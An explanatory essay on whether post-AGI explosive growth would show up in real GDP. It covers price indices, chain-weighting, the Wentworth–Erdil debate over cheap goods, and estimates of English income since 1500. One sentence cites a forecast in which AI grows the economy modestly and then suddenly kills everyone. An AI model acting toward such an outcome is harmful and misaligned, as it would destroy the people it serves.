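# Would explosive growth after AGI show up in measured GDP? The problem of measuring economic growth over centuries

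## What does real GDP measure, and what counts as explosive growth?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces for final use in a year. Real GDP is that total adjusted for price changes, and its growth rate is the standard measure of how fast an economy expands. In rich countries the rate has stayed near 2 percent a year for generations. Some economists and AI researchers expect it to reach 30 percent or more after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the work people do.

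A forecast of 30 percent growth is a forecast about real GDP, but most people who hear it picture something looser, such as plentiful goods, cures for diseases, and houses that robots put up in a day. Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that once general-purpose robots can build copies of themselves, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other. Judging that claim requires knowing what goes into real GDP.

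### Nominal GDP, real GDP and GDP per person

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the American figures, defines GDP in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* as the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting, since the price of a loaf of bread, for example, already includes the baker's flour. Adding up the value each producer adds to its inputs gives the same total, as does adding up consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. Gross world product (GWP) is the GDP of the whole world.

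Take a country that makes only bread and haircuts.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 4,000 loaves at $2.00 | 4,200 loaves at $2.10 |
| Haircuts | 100 at $20 | 101 at $22 |
| Nominal GDP (each year's own prices) | $10,000 | $11,042 |
| Real GDP (year 1 prices) | $10,000 | $10,420 |
| Population | 100 | 102 |
| Real GDP per person | $100.00 | $102.16 |

Nominal GDP rises 10.4 percent, but part of that rise comes from higher prices for bread and haircuts. At year 1 prices, year 2's output is worth $10,420, so real GDP has grown 4.2 percent and higher prices account for the other 6 percent or so. The population also grew by 2 percent, so real GDP per person grew about 2.2 percent. Real GDP per person is the relevant figure for living standards, while total real GDP matters for questions such as how large an army or research budget a country can support.

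Valuing both years at year 2's prices would give 4.17 percent instead of 4.20, a negligible difference over one year. BEA deals with the choice of prices by chain-weighting. It computes growth between each pair of neighbouring years using both years' prices, then multiplies the results together.

Correcting for prices can matter a great deal even over a short period, as the first official American estimates of national income show. The Senate ordered them in 1932, and Simon Kuznets of the National Bureau of Economic Research led the work, according to BEA's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The resulting report, the U.S. Senate's *National Income, 1929–32* (1934), shows that income paid out to individuals fell from $81.1 billion in 1929 to $48.9 billion in 1932, a drop of 40 percent. The cost-of-living index in the same table fell by about 20 percent, which implies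 that the purchasing power of those incomes fell by about a quarter.

### The spending-share rule

There is a second way to reach the 4.2 percent, and it is the more useful one for thinking about AI. Real growth is the average of the growth rates of the quantities of all the goods, with each good weighted by its share of total spending:

real growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

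Bread takes 80 percent of spending in year 1 and its quantity grows 5 percent, so it contributes 4 percentage points to growth. Haircuts take 20 percent of spending and grow 1 percent, so they contribute 0.2 points. Trammell states this rule for "real consumption", the part of output that people consume, and defines real GDP as what real consumption would be if nobody saved, so the rule applies to real GDP too.

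A good with a tiny share of spending adds little to real GDP growth, even when its output grows very fast. If a product accounts for 0.1 percent of spending and its output doubles in a year, it adds 0.1 percentage points. Growth of 30 percent a year therefore requires very fast growth in the things people spend most of their money on. If half of spending went to goods whose quantity grew 2 percent a year, the quantity of goods in the other half would have to grow 58 percent a year to bring the average to 30.

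The shares also change with the economy, and a good that becomes abundant can take up a smaller share of spending. Nominal figures are the right ones for tracking these shares because, according to BEA's *Chained-dollar estimates*, inflation-adjusted dollars do not add up properly outside the reference year.

### Why spending shares make sense as weights

Real GDP weights goods by spending, rather than by tonnage or hours of work, because prices reflect marginal utility, the extra benefit a person gets from one more unit of a good. Marginal utility normally falls as a person gets more. Someone might pay $6 for a first coffee of the day, $4 for a second and $2 for a third. At a price of $2, this person buys three, and the price matches the value of only the last cup. The buyer would have paid $12 for the three but pays $6. Nominal GDP records the $6 spent but not the $6 difference, which economists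 call consumer surplus.

That omission does little harm when changes are small. A little more of a good is worth roughly its price to the people who buy it, since they already buy until one more unit is only just worth the money. So if a good takes 20 percent of spending, 1 percent more of it is worth about 0.2 percent of total spending to consumers, which is what the rule adds to growth. The omission becomes a problem when changes are large or a new good appears.

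Adding up these small gains over many years gives a sensible measure of welfare only if everyone has the same preferences, those preferences never change, and they are homothetic. Homothetic preferences mean that rich and poor people spend the same fraction of their budget on each good at given prices, so a person with ten times the income buys ten times as much bread, haircuts and everything else.

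Under those conditions real consumption is what Trammell calls "well-behaved", and the proof is short.

1. With homothetic tastes one can give every bundle of goods a score, U, that respects people's rankings and doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles.
2. Buyers shift their money around until the last dollar brings the same benefit on every good, so prices are proportional to marginal utilities. A good's spending share therefore equals its marginal utility times its quantity, divided by the sum of the same product over all goods.
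3. A theorem of Euler's shows that for a score of this kind the sum in step 2 is U itself.
4. Weight each good's growth by its share, and the result is exactly the growth rate of U.

In the bread-and-haircuts country, growth of 4.2 percent means that people value the change about as much as they would value 4.2 percent more of both bread and haircuts. It does not mean that they are 4.2 percent happier, because U only ranks bundles. More real consumption is always better in this country, and the order of changes doesn't affect total growth. If one good adds 1 percent this year and another adds 2 percent next year, the total is about 3 percent, as it would be if the order were reversed.

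Real tastes are not like this. Trammell's example is that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. When tastes differ between people or shift with income, measured growth can depend on the order in which things happened, a property called path dependence, and is no longer guaranteed to track welfare. Trammell still thinks people should almost always choose to live in a high-GDP country over a low-GDP one, and in a richer decade of a country's history over a poorer one. Trammell's doubts are about comparing possible futures with faster and slower GDP growth, which is the comparison people make when they ask whether AGI will bring 3 percent growth or 30.

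### Kuznets's warning

Doubts about using national income to measure welfare are as old as the official figures. In the 1934 report, Kuznets wrote that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". He reasoned that judging welfare requires knowing how income is divided among people, and that no income measure accounts for what he called the reverse side of income, meaning how hard and unpleasant the work was.

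Kuznets also listed limits of national income even as a measure of production. The estimates mainly covered work whose results reach the market, so they left out the unpaid work of housewives. They also used market prices, which depend on how income is distributed. In a nation with a rich upper class, personal services to the rich would be valued much more highly than the same services in a more equal nation. This could not happen if everyone had the same homothetic tastes, because redistributing income would then leave the demand for every good unchanged.

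Kuznets's warning was narrower than people sometimes make it. On the same pages, he called income per head, adjusted for the changing value of money, "illuminating of movements in the nation's economic welfare". He objected to drawing careless conclusions from such figures, such as reading a 30 percent fall in national income as a 30 percent fall in welfare, or calling a country with twice the income twice as well off.

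### AGI, full automation and explosive growth

People who debate AI and growth have different kinds of AI in mind. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between an economist and an AI researcher, Clancy and Besiroglu consider systems that can perform most or all of the tasks humans now perform, including running companies, designing and carrying out experiments, and directing films. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) consider systems that outperform the vast majority of current workers, especially white-collar workers whose jobs are not particularly physical.

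Full automation is a stronger condition than either. It means that machines can do every task in production, including making more machines. An AI that could do any desk job would not be enough if people still had to lay the cables and build the power stations. The distinction matters because some of the most dramatic growth arguments depend on machines reproducing themselves without human help.

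*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the most careful definition of explosive growth. Growth is explosive when annual real GWP exceeds 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. If output grows every year, the previous maximum is last year's output, so the condition amounts to growth of more than 30 percent in one year. Using the maximum excludes recoveries. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 70 and it rebounded to 95 the next year, output would have grown 36 percent, but this would not count because 95 is below 130.

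Erdil and Besiroglu define output as the figures that statistical agencies produce, under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, with new products included and measurements taken often enough. By this definition, a world full of robots would not have explosive growth if its official output rose 4 percent a year.

In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy took the past rate to be about 2 percent a year per person, which puts the threshold at about 20 percent. Ten years of 20 percent growth would meet this definition but not the 130 percent test, while a single year at 35 percent would meet only the 130 percent test. Both definitions are meant to capture an "order of magnitude" increase, and 30 percent growth in world output is about ten times the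 present rate of about 3 percent.

### How far 30 percent is from today

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects world growth of 3.0 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. For the advanced economies it projects 1.7 and 1.8 percent, as the Australian Industry Group (2026) reports. Quarterly growth varies more. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 4.3 percent for the United States, up from 2.2 percent the quarter before. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by about 1 percent in the third quarter.

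| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |

Small differences in the growth rate lead to very large differences in outcome, so Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise people to first guess how much richer a country will be in fifteen years and then work out the rate. Becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7 percent growth a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year would make the country about fifty times as rich. Clancy similarly points out that ten years of 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of growth at the old rate, and that 90 years was enough to go from covered wagons to rockets.

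### Who measures AI by GDP

Executives and researchers at AI companies often state their expectations in terms of GDP, and Moll and Imas collect several examples. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested growth of roughly 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100 percent growth a year. Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5 percent as a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

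Academic economists also use GDP to measure growth, which makes it easy to see how much forecasts differ. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2 percent in total to US GDP over ten years with the view that world output could grow by more than 30 percent every year. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public for their predictions. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5 percent, a little above the 2.0 percent typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. The respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent even in that scenario, so their doubts were not mainly about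 the technology. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement among experts came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

GDP is useful here mainly because it is a common unit, which made that finding possible. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue that published estimates are hard to compare because they rest on different frameworks. Their model turns assumptions about AI into paths for GDP, wages and employment. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, and in the extreme one, growth reaches 15 percent a year. Policymakers also hear the results as GDP figures. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026, Anthropic's co-founder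 Jack Clark said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. That figure is from the extreme scenario, at 2025 prices; the modest one gives $34.1 trillion.

GDP also has the practical advantage that government agencies produce it, rather than either side of the argument. They publish it on a fixed schedule, and there is a long record of past figures, so people can bet on it. Moll has bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

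Real GDP would miss some of the effects people expect from AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a range of AI scenarios as growth paths, drawing partly on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who mainly expects growth of about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Before that happened, GDP figures would not distinguish this future from a good decade. GDP also largely excludes people's use of AI in their own households, to which Korinek and colleagues assign no value, much as Kuznets's totals excluded housewives' work. GDP counts the full fees a family pays a tutor and an accountant, but almost nothing when a free chatbot teaches the children and fills in the tax return.

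## How does the choice of prices change the measured growth rate?

In the bread-and-haircuts country, the choice between year 1's and year 2's prices hardly mattered because the price of bread relative to haircuts barely changed. The choice can matter a lot when one good becomes much cheaper than the rest, as computers did and many goods might after AGI.

Suppose a country produces 100 haircuts at $10 each in each of two years, while its computer output rises from 1 at $1,000 to 10 at $100 each.

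| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | 100 at $10 | 100 at $10 |
| Computers | 1 at $1,000 | 10 at $100 |
| Nominal GDP | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Output at year 1 prices | $2,000 | $11,000 |
| Output at year 2 prices | $1,100 | $2,000 |

People spend the same $2,000 in both years, half of it on computers, but get nine more computers in year 2. Output has grown 5.5-fold at year 1 prices but only 1.82-fold at year 2 prices. Both calculations are correct and use prices that people really paid. Economists call this dependence on the choice of prices the index-number problem.

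### Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher

Write p for a price and q for a quantity, with a small number for the year, and let Σ mean "add up over all goods". Then:

Laspeyres index = Σ p₁q₂ ÷ Σ p₁q₁ = 11,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5.5

Paasche index = Σ p₂q₂ ÷ Σ p₂q₁ = 2,000 ÷ 1,100 = 1.82

Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = √(5.5 × 1.82) = 3.16

The Laspeyres index values both years' output at the old prices, and the Paasche index values both at the new prices. The Fisher index, which Irving Fisher popularised in 1922, is their geometric mean.

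An ordinary average of 5.5 and 1.82 is 3.66, but this method gives inconsistent results when the change is reversed. If the example runs backwards, from ten computers to one, the two indices are 0.182 and 0.55, which average 0.366. A country that went from year 1 to year 2 and back would appear 34 percent richer (3.66 × 0.366 = 1.34) with exactly the output it started with. The Fisher index is 3.16 in one direction and 0.316 in the other, which multiply to 1. It also splits the change in nominal GDP exactly into a price change and a quantity change. The Fisher price index for the same two years is 0.316, and multiplying it by the quantity index of 3.16 gives 1, which matches the unchanged nominal GDP.

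The Laspeyres and Paasche figures agree if every quantity grows by the same factor, since five times as many haircuts and five times as many computers is five times the output at any prices. They also agree if all prices change by the same factor. They differ only when relative prices and relative quantities both change. The Laspeyres figure is then usually higher, because people tend to buy more of whatever has become cheaper, and the old prices it uses put a high value on the goods whose output has grown most. Economists call the resulting error substitution bias.

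In an example from BEA's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts* (Landefeld and Parker, 1995), the price of oranges doubles and people switch to apples. Fruit output grows 20 percent at the first year's prices but 6 percent at the second year's. According to an accompanying note, there is "no single answer" to which figure is correct, because each year's prices are equally valid. The note recommends the geometric mean, 13 percent.

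### Chaining the years together

The yearly growth factors that BEA chains together are Fisher indices. Suppose that in year 3 the country produces 100 haircuts at $11 and 11 computers at $90.

1. At year 2 prices, output rises from $2,000 to $2,100, a factor of 1.05.
2. At year 3 prices, it rises from $2,000 to $2,090, a factor of 1.045.
3. The Fisher index for the pair is √(1.05 × 1.045), or 1.0475.
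4. Growth since year 1 is 3.16 × 1.0475, or 3.31.

If the series starts from year 1's $2,000, real GDP is $6,325 in year 2 and $6,625 in year 3, which is growth of 4.75 percent. At year 1's prices, output rises from $11,000 in year 2 to $12,000 in year 3, or 9.1 percent. Computers make up more than nine tenths of output at those prices, although buyers spend less than half their money on them.

Shorter links also make the choice of prices matter less. Suppose the original jump from 1 computer to 10 is spread evenly over several steps, and computers stay at half of total spending throughout.

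| Number of steps | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Paasche | Chained Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 3.38 | 2.96 | 3.16 |
| 120 | 3.18 | 3.14 | 3.16 |

With ten yearly steps the three methods differ by less than 15 percent, and with monthly steps over ten years they almost coincide. The index-number problem between neighbouring periods therefore depends partly on how often statisticians collect prices. Trammell points out that statisticians would not have to choose between the first period's weights and the second's if they tracked prices and quantities continuously instead of by the quarter or the year.

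### Why BEA changed its method in 1996

Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of one base year, which it moved forward about every five years. The method was simple, and the components of real GDP added up to the total. It worked fairly well while relative prices changed slowly.

Landefeld and Parker give two reasons why measuring growth with the prices of a fixed base year stopped working. First, large swings in energy and food prices from the 1970s made measured growth in some periods sensitive to the choice of base year. Second, computer prices fell quickly while computer output grew rapidly, and both measured changes were larger after BEA began adjusting computer prices for quality in the mid-1980s. Whenever BEA updated the base year, past growth rates changed, and the revisions became an issue in debates over budget projections and monetary policy.

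Charles Jones (2002), *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, shows how the error from using fixed prices builds up. (NIPA stands for the national income and product accounts, the US system that includes GDP.) In its example, consumers always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows 10 percent a year and orange output does not grow. At year 1's prices, GDP growth starts at 5 percent, reaches about 9 percent after 25 years and approaches 10. It rises because computers make up a growing share of GDP at those prices, even though the output of neither good is growing any faster than before. Chained growth stays at 5 percent because the spending shares never change.

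Karl Whelan's *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000), a Federal Reserve Board paper, calculates US growth in 1998, during the "New Economy" boom, at the prices of four different base years.

| Prices used | US real GDP growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Chained (neighbouring years) | just under 4 percent |
| 1995 | 4.5 percent |
| 1990 | 6.5 percent |
| 1980 | 18.8 percent |
| 1970 | 37.4 percent |

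The chained figure is from Jones. Whelan notes that the other four are too low because they use broader categories of goods than BEA does. BEA's unpublished figure at 1992 prices was 6.6 percent, while Whelan's method gave 5.5 percent.

At 1970 prices, the US economy grew more than 30 percent in 1998, though nobody who lived through that year would call it an economic explosion. The threshold for explosive growth is therefore meaningful only once the pricing method is specified. Erdil and Besiroglu define output as what statistical agencies report, which for the United States means chained output. A forecaster who instead imagines the goods of 2040 and values them at 2026 prices is using the method BEA abandoned, and will get a much higher growth rate.

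Whelan also objects that using old prices means measuring the growth of an economy that could not have existed. Valuing 1998's computers at 1992 prices means imagining that people bought the 1998 quantities at 1992 prices, but they bought that many only because prices had fallen. It is therefore unclear why anyone should care how fast such an economy would have grown.

Fixed base-year prices usually understate growth in the years before the base year. Between 1977 and 1987, American manufacturing grew 1.7 percent a year at 1987 prices but 2.7 percent a year by the chained measure, a figure Jones takes from Landefeld and Parker's *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* (1997). The old method thus made past expansions look weaker than they were and the expansion of the 1990s look stronger. Landefeld and Parker estimated that it overstated growth in the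 1990s, relative to earlier expansions, by about one percentage point a year.

Later prices understate growth only when fast-growing goods become relatively cheap, which doesn't always happen. During the Korean War build-up, government spending surged and was much cheaper relative to other goods than it later became, so later prices exaggerated growth in those years. They also exaggerated the fall in output after the Second World War, because those prices were high for the military equipment that factories had stopped making.

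Chaining is also why the parts of inflation-adjusted GDP do not add up to the total. In the haircuts-and-computers country, year 2's computers are worth $10,000 at year 1 prices, more than the whole of chained GDP, $6,325. Whelan warns that subtracting real computer output from real GDP therefore understates growth in the rest of the economy. For the United States in 1996–98, it gives 2.1 percent a year for the rest of the economy, against 3.8 percent overall, which wrongly suggests that computers were responsible for nearly half of all growth. The right way to isolate a sector is to multiply its growth rate by its share of nominal spending and subtract the result from GDP growth. Dividing "real AI output" by real GDP to find AI's share of the economy would be the same mistake.

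### Wentworth's argument that GDP tracks the goods nobody revolutionised

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, drew a more radical conclusion from falling prices. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that American real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, yet an ordinary person now has a laptop, a smartphone with maps of most of the world, noise-cancelling earbuds and an internet connection. In 1960, the equivalent of any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times the average income, if anyone could have supplied it. By that reckoning, real GDP should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

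Wentworth illustrates this with an economy that has only two goods, apples and brass. People start with 3 units of each, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output triples when measured at the old prices but grows only 1.36-fold at the new prices, because brass is now so cheap that the 12 extra units add little.

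Transistors are the extreme case, since Wentworth guesses that their price has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960. The transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices, while all the world's transistors in 1960 would be worth practically nothing at today's prices. Because real GDP at recent prices mostly reflects whatever is still expensive, such as housing, Wentworth concludes that it "mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized".

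Wentworth came to think that the smoothness of the GDP curve is nearly worthless as evidence about AI, after having taken it seriously. People often argue that because growth stayed steady through electricity, cars and computers, it will probably stay steady through AI. But after a huge jump in AI, statisticians would calculate real GDP at post-jump prices. Some goods would surely not have become cheaper, and these would dominate the curve and make it look smooth. Wentworth's example is paintings by the old masters, but GDP counts new production, so the resale of an old painting adds little more than the dealer's fee. Land rents or live performances would be better examples.

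However, BEA does not calculate real GDP at recent prices, and the sixfold figure that creates the puzzle is itself chained. Wentworth acknowledges this, but he experimented with the chained method and found that the lesson was much the same over long periods. A reader adds, in a review published below the essay, that nearly all countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, now chain their figures.

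With chaining, output in the apples-and-brass example doubles, since the Fisher index is √(3 × 1.36), even though there are no more apples than before. In the haircuts-and-computers country, it more than triples with no growth in haircuts. If the number of computers grew tenfold every year and computers still took half of all spending, chained GDP would more than triple every year. A chained index gives a revolutionised good less weight only if people spend a smaller share of their money on it.

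If a good keeps a constant share s of spending while its quantity rises by a factor of Q, it multiplies chained GDP by Q to the power s. If transistors had kept half a percent of spending while their number rose a trillionfold, they would have raised real GDP by about 15 percent over the whole period. With 5 percent of spending, the same increase in transistors would have quadrupled real GDP.

When the share does fall, Wentworth's conclusion holds. Suppose computers start at half of spending and their quantity grows 25 percent a year, but their price falls 40 percent a year. Spending on computers then shrinks by a quarter each year, while spending on haircuts stays constant. At the start, computers add 12.5 percentage points to growth. Ten years later they make up 5 percent of spending and add 1.3 points, although their quantity still grows 25 percent a year. This shift of spending towards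 goods whose productivity grows slowly is known as the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol.

### Is it a mistake to give cheap goods little weight?

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 130 percent definition of explosive growth, replied in the comments below the essay that goods should usually lose weight in GDP as they get cheaper, because prices reflect marginal utility. If a good becomes a thousand times more plentiful and people still value extra units highly, its price falls slowly and it keeps a large weight. If its price collapses, extra units are worth little, and a measure of value should reflect that.

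Erdil's example was wine made in 2058. Nobody can make it today at any price, so its production cost is infinite. In 2058 the cost will drop to a few dollars a bottle. Judged by the fall in cost, this is a greater revolution than the transistor, yet nobody expects it to make 2058 a strange year. One can invent any number of such goods, and a growth measure that counted them all would be useless.

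Wentworth answered that the example confuses what it costs to make a good with what buyers would pay for it. If a pallet of 2058 wine turned up today, it would sell at auction for a finite price, perhaps not even a very high one. Erdil then switched to a good that already exists, landing a spacecraft on Mars and keeping it running. If its cost fell by a factor of a billion, consumers would probably not gain nearly a billion times as much from it.

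Erdil and Wentworth were to some extent defending different claims. Erdil was asking whether GDP weights goods sensibly as a measure of value. Wentworth was asking whether someone looking only at the GDP curve could tell that a technological revolution had happened. He argued that they could not, at least when a good's price falls by more than its consumption rises, so that total spending on it falls. His claim is correct under that condition, but the condition doesn't hold in every technological revolution.

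The American record does not fit the stronger version of the claim very well. Jones reports that equipment and software, a category that includes computers, rose from about 6 percent of nominal GDP in 1950 to about 10 percent in 2000, even as its relative price fell steeply. Businesses responded to the lower prices by spending a larger share of the economy's income on equipment and software, which raised the category's weight in chained growth. The category includes much besides electronics and excludes household spending, so this is evidence about only one important part of the economy. For AI, the corresponding question is whether people and firms will spend more or less in total on the things that AI makes cheap.

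Erdil acknowledged that chained GDP cannot show how much better life has become since 1960 without further assumptions about people's tastes, because prices reflect only the value of the last unit bought.

Wentworth is more convincing on the breadth of progress. From roughly the 1830s to the 1960s, builders gained light timber framing, standard lumber, plywood and indoor plumbing, and most other industries were improving quickly too. In recent decades rapid progress has been concentrated in information technology, and most new houses are built much as they were in the later twentieth century. A chained index shows this as slower growth, because modest gains across all spending outweigh enormous gains in a small part of it. AI that improved only software would therefore raise measured GDP much less than AI that also built houses and looked after the elderly.

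### Would fixed prices give a better measure?

Several days after publishing the essay, Wentworth added that GDP at 1960 prices was still "basically the right GDP-esque metric" for judging how crazy the future will look to people alive today. Valuing today's economy at 1960 prices shows how crazy the present would look to someone from 1960, so valuing the economy of 2060 at today's prices should show how crazy 2060 would look to us.

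Trammell disagreed in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose that next year somebody finds a way to make caviar very cheaply, and somebody else builds a car that runs on it. GDP at this year's prices could balloon without the world looking crazy. As a rough illustration, if caviar costs $2,000 a kilogram today and each car burns a tonne a year, one car's annual fuel is worth $2 million at today's prices. A hundred million of these cars would burn $200 trillion worth a year, about six times the GDP of the United States, while taking their drivers to the same places as before.

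In Trammell's 2026 version, someone turns the oceans into orange juice. At a base year's prices, this would count as an unprecedented economic expansion, but in practice it would only give people on the beach free orange juice.

The physicist Jess Riedel made the same point with real goods, in an exchange with Trammell on the forum. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and manufacturers now make close to a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At the 1949 price, a year's output is worth around 10²⁴ dollars, billions of times the world's actual GDP. With fixed early prices, the good whose output has grown fastest always comes to dominate the total, even if people don't care much about it.

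Riedel also considered the opposite approach, which starts from a fixed basket containing everything the economy produces today. Dividing GDP at each future date by the cost of producing that basket at that date shows how many times over the future economy could buy today's output. The approach is appealing because it doesn't require guessing what people in the past would have paid for future goods.

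In the haircuts-and-computers country, the year 1 basket is 100 haircuts and one computer. It costs $2,000 in year 1 and $1,100 in year 2, when nominal GDP is still $2,000, so the country can afford its old basket 1.82 times over. This ratio is again the Paasche index. If computers became free, the haircuts in the old basket would still cost $1,000, so the measure would not rise above 2 no matter how many computers the country produced. As Riedel observed, the good in today's basket that improves most slowly ends up determining the long-run growth rate. If AI made everything in the economy nearly free except childcare, this measure would mostly reflect the price of childcare.

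Fixed prices from either end of the period thus let one good determine the result, either the fastest-growing or the slowest. Riedel concluded that the kind of growth people care about depends on what they want, and that no choice of price year can avoid this. Chain-weighting at least uses what buyers wanted at the time, as shown by their spending, but it suffers from the path dependence that Trammell described. Wentworth's follow-up, *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024), describes a two-good economy that returns after four years to exactly the prices and quantities it began with, while its chained GDP has grown 25-fold.

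## Can income in 1500 be compared with income today?

Chain-weighting needs prices and quantities for every pair of neighbouring years, and for most of history nobody recorded them. Economic historians have nevertheless estimated GDP per head for 1500 and much earlier. On recent estimates, average income in Britain is now about 22 times what it was in England in 1500. That number depends on how historians fill the gaps in the record, and even with a perfect record it would be hard to say what "22 times as rich" means.

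### How historians estimate income in 1500

Most long-run figures come from the Maddison Project, a database that continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison. Maddison started from a benchmark, a comparison of countries' income levels in 1990, and projected each country's level backwards using estimates of its growth. If Britain's GDP per head was $16,400 in 1990 and had grown 15-fold since 1500, the figure for 1500 is about $1,090.

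These are international dollars, an imaginary currency meant to buy the same amount of goods everywhere. Market exchange rates would mislead, because haircuts and other services that countries cannot trade tend to be cheaper in poor countries. *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) identifies substitution bias in Maddison's method, the same error that fixed base-year prices produced in the American accounts. Newer versions of the database use 2011 dollars, and one 1990 dollar is worth about 1.59 of them.

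Long-run growth is hard to estimate. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, no official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900, and much of the work on earlier economies is indirect. Historians use wages and food prices to estimate how much food people ate, and take that as farm output. They then use the share of people living in towns to estimate the rest of the economy. If a fifth of the population lived in towns, they count farm output as four fifths of the total.

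Much better records survive from England. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) estimates annual output sector by sector, and *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020) explains how the finished series works.

1. For farming, the team multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield, and the number of animals by what each produced. The evidence includes accounts that manor officials kept for their lords and, from the mid-sixteenth century, inventories of farmers' estates.
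2. For industry, it used records such as wool and cloth exports, the number of blast furnaces in operation, duties on tin, and the number of book titles that the British Library lists.
3. For services, it combined trade, shipping and tax records with some plain assumptions. Housing and domestic service, for example, grow at the same rate as the population.
4. It weighted the three sectors by their shares of the economy, updating the weights roughly every 50 years, and divided the total by population.

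The result is a chained index in which each link spans about half a century. Because of the housing assumption, the series cannot show whether homes improved.

These estimates put English income in the late Middle Ages above $1,000 in 1990 dollars. The World Bank's poverty line in 1990 was $1 a day, or $365 a year, and Maddison took $400 as the lowest plausible average for any society. Income per head barely changed between 1500 and 1650, then grew about 0.8 percent a year in the late seventeenth century and more slowly in the eighteenth. Broadberry's growth rates imply that income rose about 2.8-fold between the 1500s and the 1850s, so it rose roughly eightfold afterwards, when the records were much better.

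The economic historian Robert Allen uses a measure of living standards that needs far less evidence. He prices a "bare bones" basket that keeps a person alive for a year, mostly the cheapest grain with a little meat, fat, cloth and fuel. He then divides a labourer's yearly earnings, usually taken as 250 days' pay, by the cost of the baskets a family needs. If a labourer earns 4 pence a day, or 1,000 pence a year, and the family's baskets cost 250 pence a year, the ratio is 4.

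Allen also uses a more generous "respectability basket". Broadberry borrowed the term in *Medieval England had a per capita income over 1000 research shows* (2010). He said that most people in medieval Britain could afford such a basket, with occasional luxuries, and that by the late Middle Ages the English ate meat, dairy produce and ale.

Counting baskets is a good way to find out how far people in 1500 were from hunger. It works poorly for comparing them with people today because it is the fixed-basket method that Riedel considered, and people who can afford a hundred baskets of oats and cloth mostly buy other things.

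### How far the figures move

Maddison's own estimate for Britain in 1500 was much lower than the recent ones.

| Estimate for 1500 | GDP per head, 1990 dollars | Britain today as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison's original figure | $714 | about 33 |
| Reconstruction from English output | about $1,100 | about 22 |

Both multiples use a present-day figure of about $24,000 in 1990 dollars, or $38,000 in 2011 dollars. The pattern holds beyond England. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, the economist Emanuele Felice concluded that European income in 1500 was significantly higher than Maddison thought, and that growth before 1800 was probably more gradual.

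An error of 0.1 percentage points in the annual growth rate changes the estimated level of income 500 years back by a factor of 1.65. Some historians give rough error margins for their series, such as 15 to 25 percent either way for Dutch output before 1510. A 20 percent margin on the English figure for 1500 would put income today at anywhere from 18 to 28 times the 1500 level.

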